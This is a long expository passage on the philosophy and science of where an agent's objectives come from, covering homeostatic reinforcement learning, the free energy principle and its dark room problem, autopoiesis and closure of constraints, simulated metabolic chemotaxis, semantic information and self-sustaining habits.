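A drink is less rewarding to a thirsty animal that is also hungry, and it is punishing to an animal that needs nothing. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that needs compete in this way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

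Other facts about appetite require n to be larger than m, and m to be larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single deficit is the square of that deficit. An animal that lacks 4 units of water gets a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 from the first unit it drinks, and 5, 3 and 1 from the next three. A fifth unit would give a reward of −1. So the thirstier the animal is, the more rewarding water is. The animal will also avoid risk. If it lacks 2 units, one unit for certain reduces its drive from 4 to 1, while an even chance of two units or none leaves an average drive of 2.

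Since reward is a change in drive, Keramati and Gutkin can prove that an animal that seeks reward also keeps its body stable. For any route that starts at drive D₀ and ends at the setpoint,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step, and γ is the discount factor. Nothing the animal does can change D₀, so the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps discounted drive lowest.

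The proof requires γ to be less than 1. For example, a direct route might take drive from 5 to 2 to 0, while a dangerous one takes it from 5 up to 9 and then to 0. Without discounting, both routes earn 5, because the extra reward for coming back down cancels the punishment for going up. With γ = 0.9, the direct route earns 4.8 and the dangerous one 4.1. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount the future to stay healthy. But this follows only if reward is the *change* in drive. An agent that received a punishment equal to its drive after every step would lose 2 on the direct route and 9 on the dangerous one, so it would choose the direct route even without discounting.

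### What the model reproduces

Clark Hull's 1940s theory that animals act to reduce their drives could not explain why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive signal. On the first day their temperature dropped sharply, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could either start warming itself at the signal or do nothing. The agent learned to warm itself because doing so kept its temperature closer to normal over the following day, and like the rats, it overheated when no ethanol followed the signal.

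A second difficulty for Hull was that food or water delivered straight into the body often fails to reward an animal, although it reduces the need just as well. David McFarland trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water, then disabled it and had a yellow key deliver water instead, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and stopped when they had drunk enough, but the second group never switched. In the model, an animal estimates from taste and texture how much an outcome will reduce its drive, and learns from this estimate. An animal can't taste water delivered to its stomach, so the estimated reduction is zero. The same assumption explains why animals like saccharine, which tastes like sugar but provides no energy.

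This is a good explanation, but it separates what the animal pursues from what its body needs. The animal learns from an estimate of how much an outcome will help its body, and the proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable holds only while that estimate is unbiased. An animal may keep pecking for saccharine because it estimates a benefit, even though saccharine does not restore its blood sugar.

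Keramati and Gutkin's account of overeating makes the difficulty more precise. They add a bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, whatever the state of the body. In their simulation, an agent with the bonus eats past its setpoint and stays there. They then show that, when drive is the square of the deficit, three descriptions of this agent are mathematically equivalent:

- its setpoint is normal, but it gets an extra reward of T from each portion
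- it gets no extra reward, but its setpoint is higher by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrition in a portion
- its setpoint is normal, but it underestimates how full it is by T/(2K)

If T is 4 and K is 1, the second agent's setpoint is 2 units higher. The agent overeats on the first and third descriptions, but on the second it eats the right amount for an agent of its kind. All three agents eat the same meals, so we can't learn from the meals alone which setpoint an animal has. To call the behaviour overeating, we need other evidence of what is good for the animal, such as the effect of the extra weight on its heart.

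The model explains why a particular thing is rewarding to a particular animal at a particular time, which the reward hypothesis leaves open. Some evidence from neuroscience also supports it. Hormones that signal hunger, such as ghrelin, excite the dopamine neurons thought to carry the learning signal, while leptin and insulin, which signal plentiful energy, inhibit them. But the model takes the setpoints and the shape of the drive function as given, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determined both. They also acknowledge that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves for their offspring, and that the model does not cover rewards such as company and novelty, for which no regulated quantity is known.

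### Setpoints for careers

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield try to extend the model to such cases. They start from what they call the reward paradox, the point Weinbaum and Veitas also made, that the natural world does not provide rewards. An animal that eats an apple gets only a taste and has to work out for itself what the taste is worth. They propose that people learn new setpoints for abstract quantities such as financial security, moral worth and professional status, and that reward is progress towards these setpoints.

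To maximise reward, a student choosing a career would have to compare an enormous number of possible lives. On Juechems and Summerfield's account, she instead adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer, which gives her reasons to get into law school, study for her exams and stay at home on Friday night. They cite New York taxi drivers who behaved as if they had a setpoint for the day's earnings. The drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would have paid well.

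In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people filled a virtual zoo by choosing between offers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned the same as one with 2 of each. Participants weighed the size of an offer and the imbalance in their zoo about equally. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This is some evidence that the brain can handle lions and elephants the way the model handles food and water. It doesn't show that people form such setpoints for themselves, because the experimenters' payment rule rewarded balance.

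The extension also loses an attractive feature of the original model, in which the limits of survival show where a setpoint ought to be. A body temperature of 45 °C is fatal, whatever anyone thinks of it, but the student will not die if she becomes a dentist. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* similarly includes social variables among an agent's essential variables, alongside metabolic and thermal ones. Loneliness is bad for people, and extreme isolation may shorten their lives, but most ambitions have no lethal limit from which to derive a setpoint.

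Juechems and Summerfield recognize the difficulty of explaining where the new setpoints come from. If people choose goals because achieving them is rewarding, and achieving them is rewarding because they are goals, the explanation is circular. They suggest that some goals are means to simpler ones and that others come from friends or advertising, but they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed". Means to simpler goals are what Wang called derivative goals, and taking goals from friends doesn't explain where the friends got them.

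### From drive to surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is meant to offer a more general starting point than a list of setpoints. Anything that persists as a recognisable kind of thing must spend most of its time in a fairly small range of states. A living fish is nearly always in water, and a living human body is nearly always close to 37 °C. According to the principle, we can therefore describe whatever persists as if it acted to avoid states that are improbable for a thing of its kind. The *surprise* of a state is −ln p, where p is its probability, so rare states have high surprise. In this technical sense, a body at 42 °C is in a surprising state even if the person expected that temperature.

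Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive and surprise are equal apart from a constant. They assume that the probability of finding an animal in a given bodily state is proportional to e^(−D). The setpoint is then about 148 times as probable as a state with a drive of 5. When the thirsty and hungry animal drank and reduced its drive from 5 to 4, it moved to a state about 2.7 times as probable. An animal that reduces its drives is moving towards the states its species is usually in.

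An organism cannot calculate its surprise directly, because it has access only to its senses, and the same sensation can have many causes. Friston's theory therefore uses a quantity called *free energy*:

F = −ln p(o) + (the gap between the organism's guess and the best possible guess)

Here o is what the organism senses, and the guess is about what caused it. The gap is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. An organism can reduce free energy by improving its guess, which corresponds to perception, or by acting so that it senses something more probable. For example, a man who feels cold can conclude that the window is open, and can also close it.

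The probability p(o) comes from a model that the theory attributes to the organism, and preferences enter the equations through this model. If the model gives warm skin a high probability, cold skin is surprising, and the organism will act to get warm. It would act to cool down if the model gave cold skin a high probability instead. In *active inference*, the theory of behaviour based on Friston's principle, a preference is a kind of expectation, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has a reward that is separate from its beliefs about the world.

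This is easier to see when an agent plans. It scores each plan π by its *expected free energy* and favours plans with low scores:

G(π) = E[−ln p(o | C)] − E[information gain]

The first term is the average surprise of the plan's outcomes, measured against the agent's preferences C. The second is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world.

Suppose a mouse expects, in the sense of preferring, to find food with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1. It can stay in its dark hole, where there is certainly no food. It can go to a feeder that gives food at random half the time. Or it can open a box that is equally likely to be always full or always empty, and learn which.

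| Plan | Surprise, given the preferences | Information gain | Expected free energy | Expected free energy if the preferences are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hole | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Try the feeder | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Open the box | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The mouse does best to open the box, which offers the same chance of food as the feeder and also provides some information. The last column differs only in that the two preferences are swapped, so the mouse expects nothing with a probability of 0.9 and food with a probability of 0.1. It then does best to stay where it is.

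The preferences therefore play the same role as a reward function. Setting p(o | C) proportional to e^r turns a reward r for each outcome into preferences. The first mouse's preferences correspond to a reward for food about 2.2 higher than the reward for nothing. Researchers who simulate such an agent write C into the program, just as others write in a reward.

The place of information gain in the equation is open to dispute, so although it does not depend on C, it may not be an objective that the theory itself supplies. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued in 2021 that simply applying the definition of free energy to future outcomes doesn't reward exploration. Theorists get a curious agent by choosing the version with information gain subtracted. Curiosity may well be sensible to build in, as the simulated birds searching for worms showed, but it doesn't follow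 just from the fact that an agent persists.

Pezzulo and colleagues (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, use the theory to connect goals like dining out with bodily needs. They propose that an organism has expectations at many levels, and that the more elaborate ones developed to serve bodily regulation but can guide behaviour independently. Someone may look for a fancy restaurant without being hungry, and arriving there does not raise their blood sugar until they eat. This explains better than a simple drive how a goal can persist after the need behind it has gone. But it has the same gap as the student's setpoint, because many different expectations could serve the same need, and the need for food does not explain why this person wants a fancy restaurant.

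### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there? Critics have raised this *dark room problem* against Friston's theory since its early days, and Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark discussed it at length in a 2012 dialogue.

The main reply is that a dark room is surprising for a creature like us. Surprise depends on the organism's model, and humans do not expect to spend their lives in the dark. A person in the room will also get hungry and thirsty, and these sensations are improbable for a healthy human. A blind cave fish lives in the dark, so on this view it expects darkness.

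This answers the objection as critics first put it, but it uses "expect" in an unusual way. A prisoner who has spent ten years in a dark cell has good reason to expect darkness tomorrow, but he still wants to get out. If his expectations followed the evidence, the cell would stop surprising him and he would have no motive to leave. Defenders answer that some expectations, especially those about the body, are hard to revise. The prisoner can predict that he will be hungry while his body goes on "expecting" to be fed. That seems a reasonable description of hunger. But an expectation that guides action and persists despite contrary evidence is much like a desire, and we still need to know why the organism has this one.

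A theorist who infers a woman's expectations from her behaviour also risks explaining too much, because the theorist can say she expected light if she leaves the room and darkness if she stays. Inferring preferences from behaviour raises the same familiar problem. In both cases, the remedy is to find independent evidence of the expectations or preferences and then predict what she will do. Evidence about the body sometimes makes this possible. We know roughly how long a person can go without water, so we can predict that she will leave within a few days if the room has no tap.

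Another reply is that an agent that values information gain will leave a room where there is nothing left to learn. Some agents will, but this depends on the balance between information gain and the agent's preferences. The mouse that preferred to find nothing stayed in its hole, although it could have learned something by opening the box. And if an agent already knew its world completely, the information term would be zero, and its preferences alone would determine whether it went out.

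### Whose norm?

A candle flame also persists for a while in a narrow range of states. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit descriptions in terms of probable states. They argue that such descriptions cannot show which of these systems produce the boundaries and constraints that keep them going. If every persisting thing avoids surprise, avoiding surprise does not distinguish a bacterium, which may have something at stake, from a pendulum, which surely doesn't.

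In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues examine how the free energy principle uses *Markov blankets* to separate a thing from its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables such that, once we know their values, the inside and the outside give us no further information about each other. Suppose that, in some model, the weather affects the plants in a greenhouse only through the temperature of the glass. That temperature is then a Markov blanket around the plants. If the modeller adds an open door, it no longer is. Bruineberg and colleagues accept blankets as a statistical tool but argue that finding one in a model does not prove that an organism has a boundary there. This matters for norms because a state is improbable only relative to a particular system. If the modeller's choice of variables determines what that system is, it also helps to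 determine what counts as going wrong.

Kathryn Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) focuses on the difference between being stable and staying alive. A stone persists because it is hard to break, while a living cell persists only because it keeps rebuilding itself. A description of which states are probable can be equally accurate for both, so it leaves out the rebuilding that makes persistence something the cell might fail at.

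Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer raise a different problem in *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022). The standard mathematics assumes a steady state, in which a system has a fixed set of possible states and tends to return to the probable ones. But a living thing's history changes which states are possible for it. A caterpillar spends its time chewing leaves, but once it becomes a butterfly, it never chews a leaf again. The old probabilities no longer apply to it, so the change isn't a failure to return to its probable states.

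Friston and others have replied to this last objection by restating the principle in terms of whole paths through time. A caterpillar's most probable path can include turning into a butterfly, so development as such is no longer a problem. The reply is less convincing for changes that have no typical course, such as taking up painting at sixty, because it is hard to say what the relevant probabilities are or where they would come from.

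Many defenders of the free energy principle answer the complaint about candles by saying that the principle was never meant to pick out living things. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which lets us calculate the path of a thrown ball by finding the path that makes a certain quantity stationary, even though the ball isn't trying to do this. On this reading, the free energy principle is a method for building models, and the fact that it applies to candles doesn't refute it. López-Díaz and Gershenson themselves keep active inference as a modelling tool. But if the principle is a modelling method, it describes a system's preferences without explaining how the system came to have them or whether they are its own.

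Other defenders distinguish organisms from simpler systems. In 2018, Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues did this by separating "adaptive" from "mere" active inference. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam fall into step, and one can describe each as predicting the other, but neither can prepare for a future disturbance. An organism can model what would happen if it acted in various ways and choose between them. This is an important difference between the mouse and the pendulum, but a robot that plans its cleaning around its battery can do the same as the mouse, and its preferences came from its manufacturer.

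A defender could also say that an organism's preferences are its own because it would not exist unless it mostly satisfied them. But probable states are not always good ones. Most tadpoles die before they become frogs, many of them eaten by fish or beetles. Being eaten is therefore quite likely for a tadpole, but if anything counts as a failure for a tadpole, this does. We could consider only the states of *living* tadpoles, among which being digested is very rare, but then we have used survival to select the states before calculating any probabilities. Ashby also relied on survival when he found his limits by watching which animals died, and we do the same with setpoints if we judge them by whether they keep the animal alive. We could select the states of burning candles in the same way, and going out would be very rare among them. To say that the tadpole fails when it is eaten, while the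 candle merely goes out, we would need to find a difference in how the two keep going.

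## Can a system's own organisation give it objectives?

A tadpole makes most of the parts that keep it going. Its cells build the gut that digests its food, and the food provides material for repairing the gut. A candle flame also keeps going for a while, but it doesn't make its own wick. Some biologists and philosophers think this difference gives the tadpole something at stake, and so a standard of success that nobody has to supply. Their claim is mainly about what makes an objective a system's own, and only secondarily about what caused the objective.

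### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network running and give it a boundary. In a cell, chemical reactions make the fatty molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own machinery and buildings.

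Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio made this more precise in 2015 with the idea of *closure of constraints*. A constraint channels a process without being altered by it over the time the process takes. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. Over hours or days, however, the enzyme breaks down and the cell has to replace it. Replacing it requires other constraints, which also wear out:

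| Constraint | What it channels | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes that break down sugar | The release of energy | Ribosomes, which assemble proteins |
| Ribosomes | The assembly of proteins | Other enzymes and ribosomes, using energy from sugar |
| Membrane | The movement of chemicals in and out | Enzymes that make fatty molecules |

A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on others in the set to produce it and also helps to produce others. A cell still needs sugar and water from outside, because closure applies to the constraints, not the materials. A cyclic process does not necessarily have this closure. Water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and flows back, but this cycle does not produce the sun that drives it or the hills that direct it.

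A cell's constraints are also *precarious*, meaning that, unlike the cleaning robot's frame and motors, they would soon decay if the rest of the system stopped working. Jaeger and colleagues think this sets a lower bound for an organism's norms: "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive".

This account easily handles two cases that are difficult for theories based on ancestry. The mutant bacterium with the new receptor succeeds as soon as it finds sugar, because the sugar helps it rebuild itself, and Swampman's heart has a function as soon as he exists.

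### Better and worse

Self-production, or autopoiesis, separates only existing from not existing. A cell with a leaking membrane is just as autopoietic as a healthy one, as long as it can still make its parts. Once it can't, it no longer exists, and nothing can be bad for it. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that autopoiesis therefore gives an organism no better or worse, and he added a further requirement, *adaptivity*. An adaptive system responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its survival, and it can turn back before it reaches them. For example, when bacteria swell in fresh water, the stretching opens channels in the membrane that release dissolved substances before the cell bursts.

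Ashby's homeostat also changed its behaviour at a limit, but that limit was an angle Ashby had chosen, whereas the bacterium's limit is the point at which it could no longer produce itself.

A leak seems to be bad even for a cell that does nothing about it, since it brings the cell closer to falling apart. Adaptivity still adds something, because the difference between better and worse affects what a cell does only if the cell can respond to it.

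### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, use these ideas to say what an agent is. They give three conditions:

- *individuality*: the system itself, and not an observer, determines what belongs to it
- *asymmetry*: the system is an active source of its exchanges with its environment
- *normativity*: it regulates those exchanges according to norms

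They conclude that an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its dealings with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Here are the conditions applied to three familiar cases:

| | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Partly: its heat vaporises the wax it burns, but the wick comes from outside | Weak: it draws in air, but only as hot gas rises | No: it does nothing different when the wax runs low |
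| Thermostat | No: a factory made it and its parts | Limited: it switches the heating on and off | Only to a temperature that somebody set |
| Bacterium | Yes: it makes its own membrane and enzymes | Yes: it swims, using its own energy | Yes: it changes how often it tumbles, and this helps it find food |

The flame helps to keep itself going but doesn't regulate anything, while the thermostat regulates temperature, which makes no difference to its own existence. If we put the thermostat in a cold shed where frost would crack its electronics, it would help to preserve itself by keeping the shed warm. But it still would not make or repair any of its parts, so it would fail the condition of individuality. Whether it has a stake therefore depends on whether a system must produce its own parts to have one, or whether needing to protect them is enough.

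Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict their definition to living things, so a machine that met all three conditions would be an agent, whatever it was made of.

### Steering by metabolism

Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals. A bacterium can regulate its movement using sensors for particular chemicals, or its swimming can depend directly on how well its metabolism is working. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) simulated the second method in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*.

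Each simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that uses an energy source and a raw material to make more of itself. The catalyst also breaks down, so it disappears if supplies run out. The more catalyst there is, the more often the bacterium tumbles. A hungry bacterium therefore wanders at random, and one in a rich spot tumbles so often that it stays there. It has no sensors, yet when Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square, they gathered around the food. Further experiments gave these results:

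- If another food was available everywhere, the bacteria largely stopped gathering at the original source.
- If there were two sources of food and a chemical blocked the digestion of one, the bacteria left that source but continued to gather at the other.
- A poison that interfered with metabolism repelled them, although they had no sensor for it.
- One food attracted only those bacteria that had already picked up a substance they needed to digest it.

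The same chemical can be relevant to one bacterium and irrelevant to another, depending on what it does for each one's metabolism. Egbert and colleagues suggest that steering by metabolism would help a bacterium deal with two substances that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. It would approach the mixture and avoid each substance on its own, whereas a bacterium with fixed sensors would have to evolve special machinery for the combination.

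The simulation shows that metabolism could steer a cell, but real bacteria do not rely on it so completely. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot digest and ignores some that it can. Later researchers found that metabolism does influence movement in several species, including *E. coli*. Egbert and colleagues also chose the rule that more catalyst means more tumbling. If they had reversed it, well-fed bacteria would have swum away from food and starving ones would have stayed where they were. The metabolism would be the same under either rule, which supports Di Paolo's view that self-production does not guarantee adaptivity.

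*Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013) compares metabolic steering with a fixed sensor rule. In this simpler model, a cell dies if its metabolic product runs out or builds up until the cell bursts. Some combinations of product and food are *viable*, meaning the cell will survive if the food stays at its current level. Others are *precarious*, meaning the cell is alive but will die unless the food level changes. This distinction gives an exact sense in which one living cell can be worse off than another.

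Egbert tested four rules from many starting points, after choosing settings for each that gave the best survival he could find:

| Rule | How the cell behaves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sensor | Seeks a set concentration of food | Survived from more starting points than the product-level rule |
| Product level | Seeks more food when product is low, less when it is high | Survived from the fewest starting points |
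| Change in product | Seeks more food when product is falling, less when it is rising | Did better than both rules above, but sometimes settled close to death |
| Switch | Follows changes in product when product is low, and the food sensor when it is high | Survived from the most starting points |

The fixed sensor fails in some cases because no single concentration of food is always right. A cell with very little product in very rich surroundings needs even more food for a while to restart its metabolism. The fixed sensor takes the cell to a lower concentration, where it starves. Starting from the same state, the product-level rule keeps raising the food supply until product reaches its target. By then there is so much food that the cell bursts.

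Metabolic steering is therefore not always better than a fixed sensor. A bacterium also has a stake in what happens to it without metabolic steering, since a cell with a fixed sensor still dies if it starves. Such a cell can reach its sensor's target and die, so reaching the target is not the standard of success. The cell's chemistry determines what it needs, which is why we can call the sensor's rule mistaken. In the simulation, the chemistry only partly determines those needs, because Egbert added the bursting limit to make regulation harder, whereas a real cell's limits do not depend on a programmer.

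### Could such an organisation arise by itself?

Deacon proposed the autogen as a self-maintaining system that could have arisen without a designer. It combines two processes that would each soon stop on their own. In one, two kinds of catalyst speed up each other's production, but they use up their raw materials and drift apart. In the other, molecules assemble into a shell, as the proteins of some viruses do, until no loose ones are left. If the catalysis also produces shell molecules, shells tend to form where the catalysts are most concentrated and enclose them. When a shell breaks, the catalysts spill out, react again and produce molecules for a new shell.

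Hamidi and Deacon consider the autogen a minimal form of agency, because it can succeed or fail at persisting and nobody supplied that standard. There is a good case for calling it an individual. But it repairs itself only after breaking and does nothing to avoid breaking, so it seems unlikely to meet Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity. López-Díaz and Gershenson call this kind of organisation only a candidate for minimal autonomy, and want evidence that it regenerates its constraints.

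Miguel Aguilera and Xabier Barandiaran's 2024 model, Thermina, uses stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of energy and randomness in small systems. Its self-maintaining state continually produces entropy, roughly disorder. Hamidi and Deacon object that Aguilera and Barandiaran added a "charger" from outside and designed the model's geometry to guarantee that it would use energy productively. An autogen would have to produce the corresponding constraint itself.

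Deacon has an interest in this comparison because he proposed the autogen. One can also learn how a self-maintaining system behaves without explaining its origin, as Egbert did. But the criticism is fair if the aim is to show that organisation alone can give a system objectives, because the charger is outside help. The autogen needs no charger, but it is still a hypothesis about chemistry.

### Measuring what matters for survival

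If survival sets the standard, it should also determine which information is relevant to a system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn this idea into a measure. Ordinary information theory measures how much we can learn about the state of one thing from the state of another, useful or not. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information *semantic*, or meaningful, if a system needs it to keep existing. They identify it by asking how scrambling it would affect the system's survival.

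Some birds hide food and remember where. If we moved each bird to a random place in the forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and more birds would die over the next year. Swapping rocks between fields would not change how many crumbled to dust in a year. A hurricane moved to another area with a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere would be in much the same state an hour later. The bird's information about its surroundings is therefore valuable to it in a way that a rock's or hurricane's is not.

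Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's *viability*, V, by how predictable its state is at some chosen later time:

V = −S = Σ p log₂ p

S is the entropy, which rises as the probability p spreads more widely over possible states. The value of information is the viability with the information intact minus the viability after the information is scrambled.

Suppose food is in one of two places, and a bird that knows which one is certain to survive. Count being alive as one state, and suppose a dead bird's remains are equally likely to end up in any of eight states. A bird that knows where the food is has an entropy of 0. If that knowledge is scrambled, the bird has an even chance of going to the wrong place and dying, so its entropy is 2.5 bits. The value of the information is therefore 2.5 bits, although the amount of information is only 1 bit, because it answers a question with two equally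 likely answers.

The bird may also have 1,000 bits of information about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the most thorough scrambling of the bird's information that leaves its viability unchanged. Here that removes all 1,000 bits and leaves one meaningful bit. Information can also have negative value, as when a mutant bacterium detects food and swims away from it.

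Entropy is a reasonable choice because very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate, the atoms of an *E. coli* cell can form about 2^46,000,000 arrangements for every one that makes a living cell. If a system's state is spread over a large share of these, it is almost certainly dead. But a system can have low entropy and be dead. If scrambling killed every bird and all the remains ended up in the same state, the entropy would be 0 again, and the information that had kept the birds alive would have no value on this measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert recognise this problem and suggest the probability of staying alive as an alternative measure, but somebody would then have to specify which states count as alive.

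They also acknowledge that the scientist chooses how to measure viability. They defend their choice by pointing out that it applies to any physical system and that almost any other goal requires a system to keep existing. This makes survival a better general standard than a goal invented for one case. But a measure that applies to rocks as well as birds can't show that either has something at stake. It identifies which information is relevant to a system's persistence, and we need a separate argument, such as the one from closure, to show that persisting is a success for the bird.

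### Four conditions and how to test them

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that people often confuse four conditions when they discuss agency:

| Condition | What the system does | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the constraints it depends on, while taking in matter and energy | Order without self-made constraints, as in a flame |
| Goal-directedness | Compensates for disturbances in ways that keep it viable | Pursuing a goal that somebody assigned, or just settling into equilibrium |
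| Agency | Uses an internal structure that it maintains and revises to act in light of possible futures | Fixed feedback, as in a thermostat |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense and do, and what counts as viable for it | Adjusting settings within a fixed range of possibilities |

Systems need not meet these conditions in order. A virus, for instance, takes part in evolution without being autonomous, because it relies on its host for much of what it needs to reproduce. This account also sets a stricter standard for agency than Barandiaran and colleagues do. Egbert's simulated bacteria respond to the current state of their metabolism but do not anticipate anything, so under this account they seem to be goal-directed at most.

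López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a test for autonomy in which researchers first state what system they are studying, its boundary and the period of study. The researchers then identify the constraints and map which ones produce or maintain others. Next, they disturb a constraint and see whether the system replaces it, ruling out general damage as an explanation for any effects. Finally, they check whether the results hold for other reasonable boundaries and timescales.

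One of several proposed scores, the *Semantic Closure Index*, measures how far a system maintains its own "interpreters", the parts that connect signals to their effects. Each interpreter has a weight for its importance to viability:

index = weight of working interpreters that the system itself maintains / total weight of interpreters

If a cell has three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an experimenter has to keep supplying the one with weight 2, the index is 8/10 = 0.8. An ordinary thermostat would score 0, because it maintains none of its interpreters.

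The test for anticipation has two parts. Researchers first ask whether knowing a system's internal variables helps predict its future viability, beyond what they can predict from its surroundings and immediate reactions. They then disrupt those variables and check whether this harms the system's ability to act to stay viable more than similar damage elsewhere does. Both parts are necessary because internal variables might predict the future without affecting what the system does, or might affect it through ordinary feedback rather than anticipation.

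López-Díaz and Gershenson describe this programme as preliminary and do not treat any single score as decisive. It has the advantage that experiments could provide evidence against their theory, for example if the systems it classified as strong agents turned out only to adjust settings within a fixed set of connections. But researchers must choose the viability variables before they start, and the tests show only whether a certain organisation is present, not whether that organisation gives a system something at stake.

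A dialysis machine does work that the patient's kidneys used to do, so the patient depends more on outside constraints, yet nobody would conclude that the patient has less at stake. A defender of the closure account could reply, correctly, that the rest of the body still produces itself. But then having a stake does not vary with the degree of closure, and the defender has to say how much closure is enough.

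### Does a need make a norm?

Hume complained that writers on morality often move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The organisational account may seem to make the same unexplained move, from the fact that a bacterium needs sugar to go on existing to the claim that getting sugar is good for it. A hurricane needs warm water to go on existing, but few people think it is bad for the hurricane to reach land and lose that water.

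Defenders can reply that they are claiming only that a bacterium does well or badly by a standard its own organisation sets, and are not trying to derive a moral duty from this. A doctor can agree that antibiotics are bad for the bacteria and still be right to prescribe them.

This answers Hume's complaint about morality, but someone can still ask why persistence should be the standard. A bacterium also warms its surroundings slightly, and nobody thinks it is succeeding at that. The idea of closure gives a good reason to single out persistence from the bacterium's other effects. The bacterium's enzymes are still there because enzymes like them helped the cell to replace its parts, whereas the warming does not help explain why they are there. Closure also separates the bacterium from the hurricane, which does not make a set of parts that maintain one another.

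According to this argument, then, the bacterium has a standard that no outsider has to supply. It is less clear that anything matters *to* the bacterium. If mattering requires feeling, closure is not enough, because a cell could replace its enzymes without feeling anything. Someone who takes this view can accept this account of success and failure and still deny that the bacterium has a concern of its own.

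### Self-sacrifice

Pacific salmon stop eating when they return to fresh water. They use up their reserves swimming upstream, spawn and die soon afterwards. If what is good for a salmon is whatever keeps it alive, then the thing it works hardest at counts as a failure.

Some defenders reply that the organisation can extend over generations. Eggs grow into salmon that produce more eggs, so spawning helps to maintain the cycle that produced the salmon. This explains why spawning is a success, but the success belongs to a line of salmon and not to the individual that dies. A honeybee colony also maintains itself, since workers feed larvae that become workers, so a worker's fatal sting can be a success for the colony. *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (Moss, 2024) looks to cooperation for the beginnings of norms in nature, which suggests another reason not to start from the lone individual.

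The same event can, without contradiction, be good for a colony and bad for a bee, just as overtime can benefit a company and ruin an employee's health. But the organisational account, like the one based on ancestry, leaves open which standard is the bee's own. It also does not easily account for a woman who runs into a burning house to save a stranger's child. Saving the child is clearly her goal, even though she may be maintaining neither her own body nor her line of descent.

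### Goals that have nothing to do with survival

Many human goals, such as winning a chess game, have little to do with staying alive. If survival is only a lower bound for norms, as Jaeger and colleagues propose, other norms must have another source.

One proposal is that behaviour can maintain itself as a body does. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) uses a computational model to present habits as patterns that keep themselves going and interact with other habits. On Barandiaran's definition, quoted in *Bringing Forth Within*, a habit forms when a way of behaving and the mechanisms that produce it stabilise each other, and repetition strengthens the habit. A habit therefore needs certain conditions, such as frequent enough repetition, to survive, and these conditions set norms for it.

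A habit could have limits of its own that do not depend on what the body needs. Suppose a woman's habit of taking an evening walk gains 1 point of strength with each walk and loses a tenth of its strength every day. If she walks daily, its strength levels off at 10. Suppose also that she feels an urge to go out only when the strength is at least 4. After eight missed days it is about 4.3, and the habit can still recover. After nine it is about 3.9, and the habit dies out unless something else gets her out of the house.

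According to *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, people may prefer one of several equally effective ways of doing something because it is habitual and comfortable. Maintaining a habit could explain why someone takes the same route to work every day when other routes are just as quick. It could also help explain what Wang called goal alienation, in which a goal persists after the reason for it has gone. The robot that keeps returning to its charger would be maintaining a pattern of its own if each visit made the next more likely and the pattern faded without visits.

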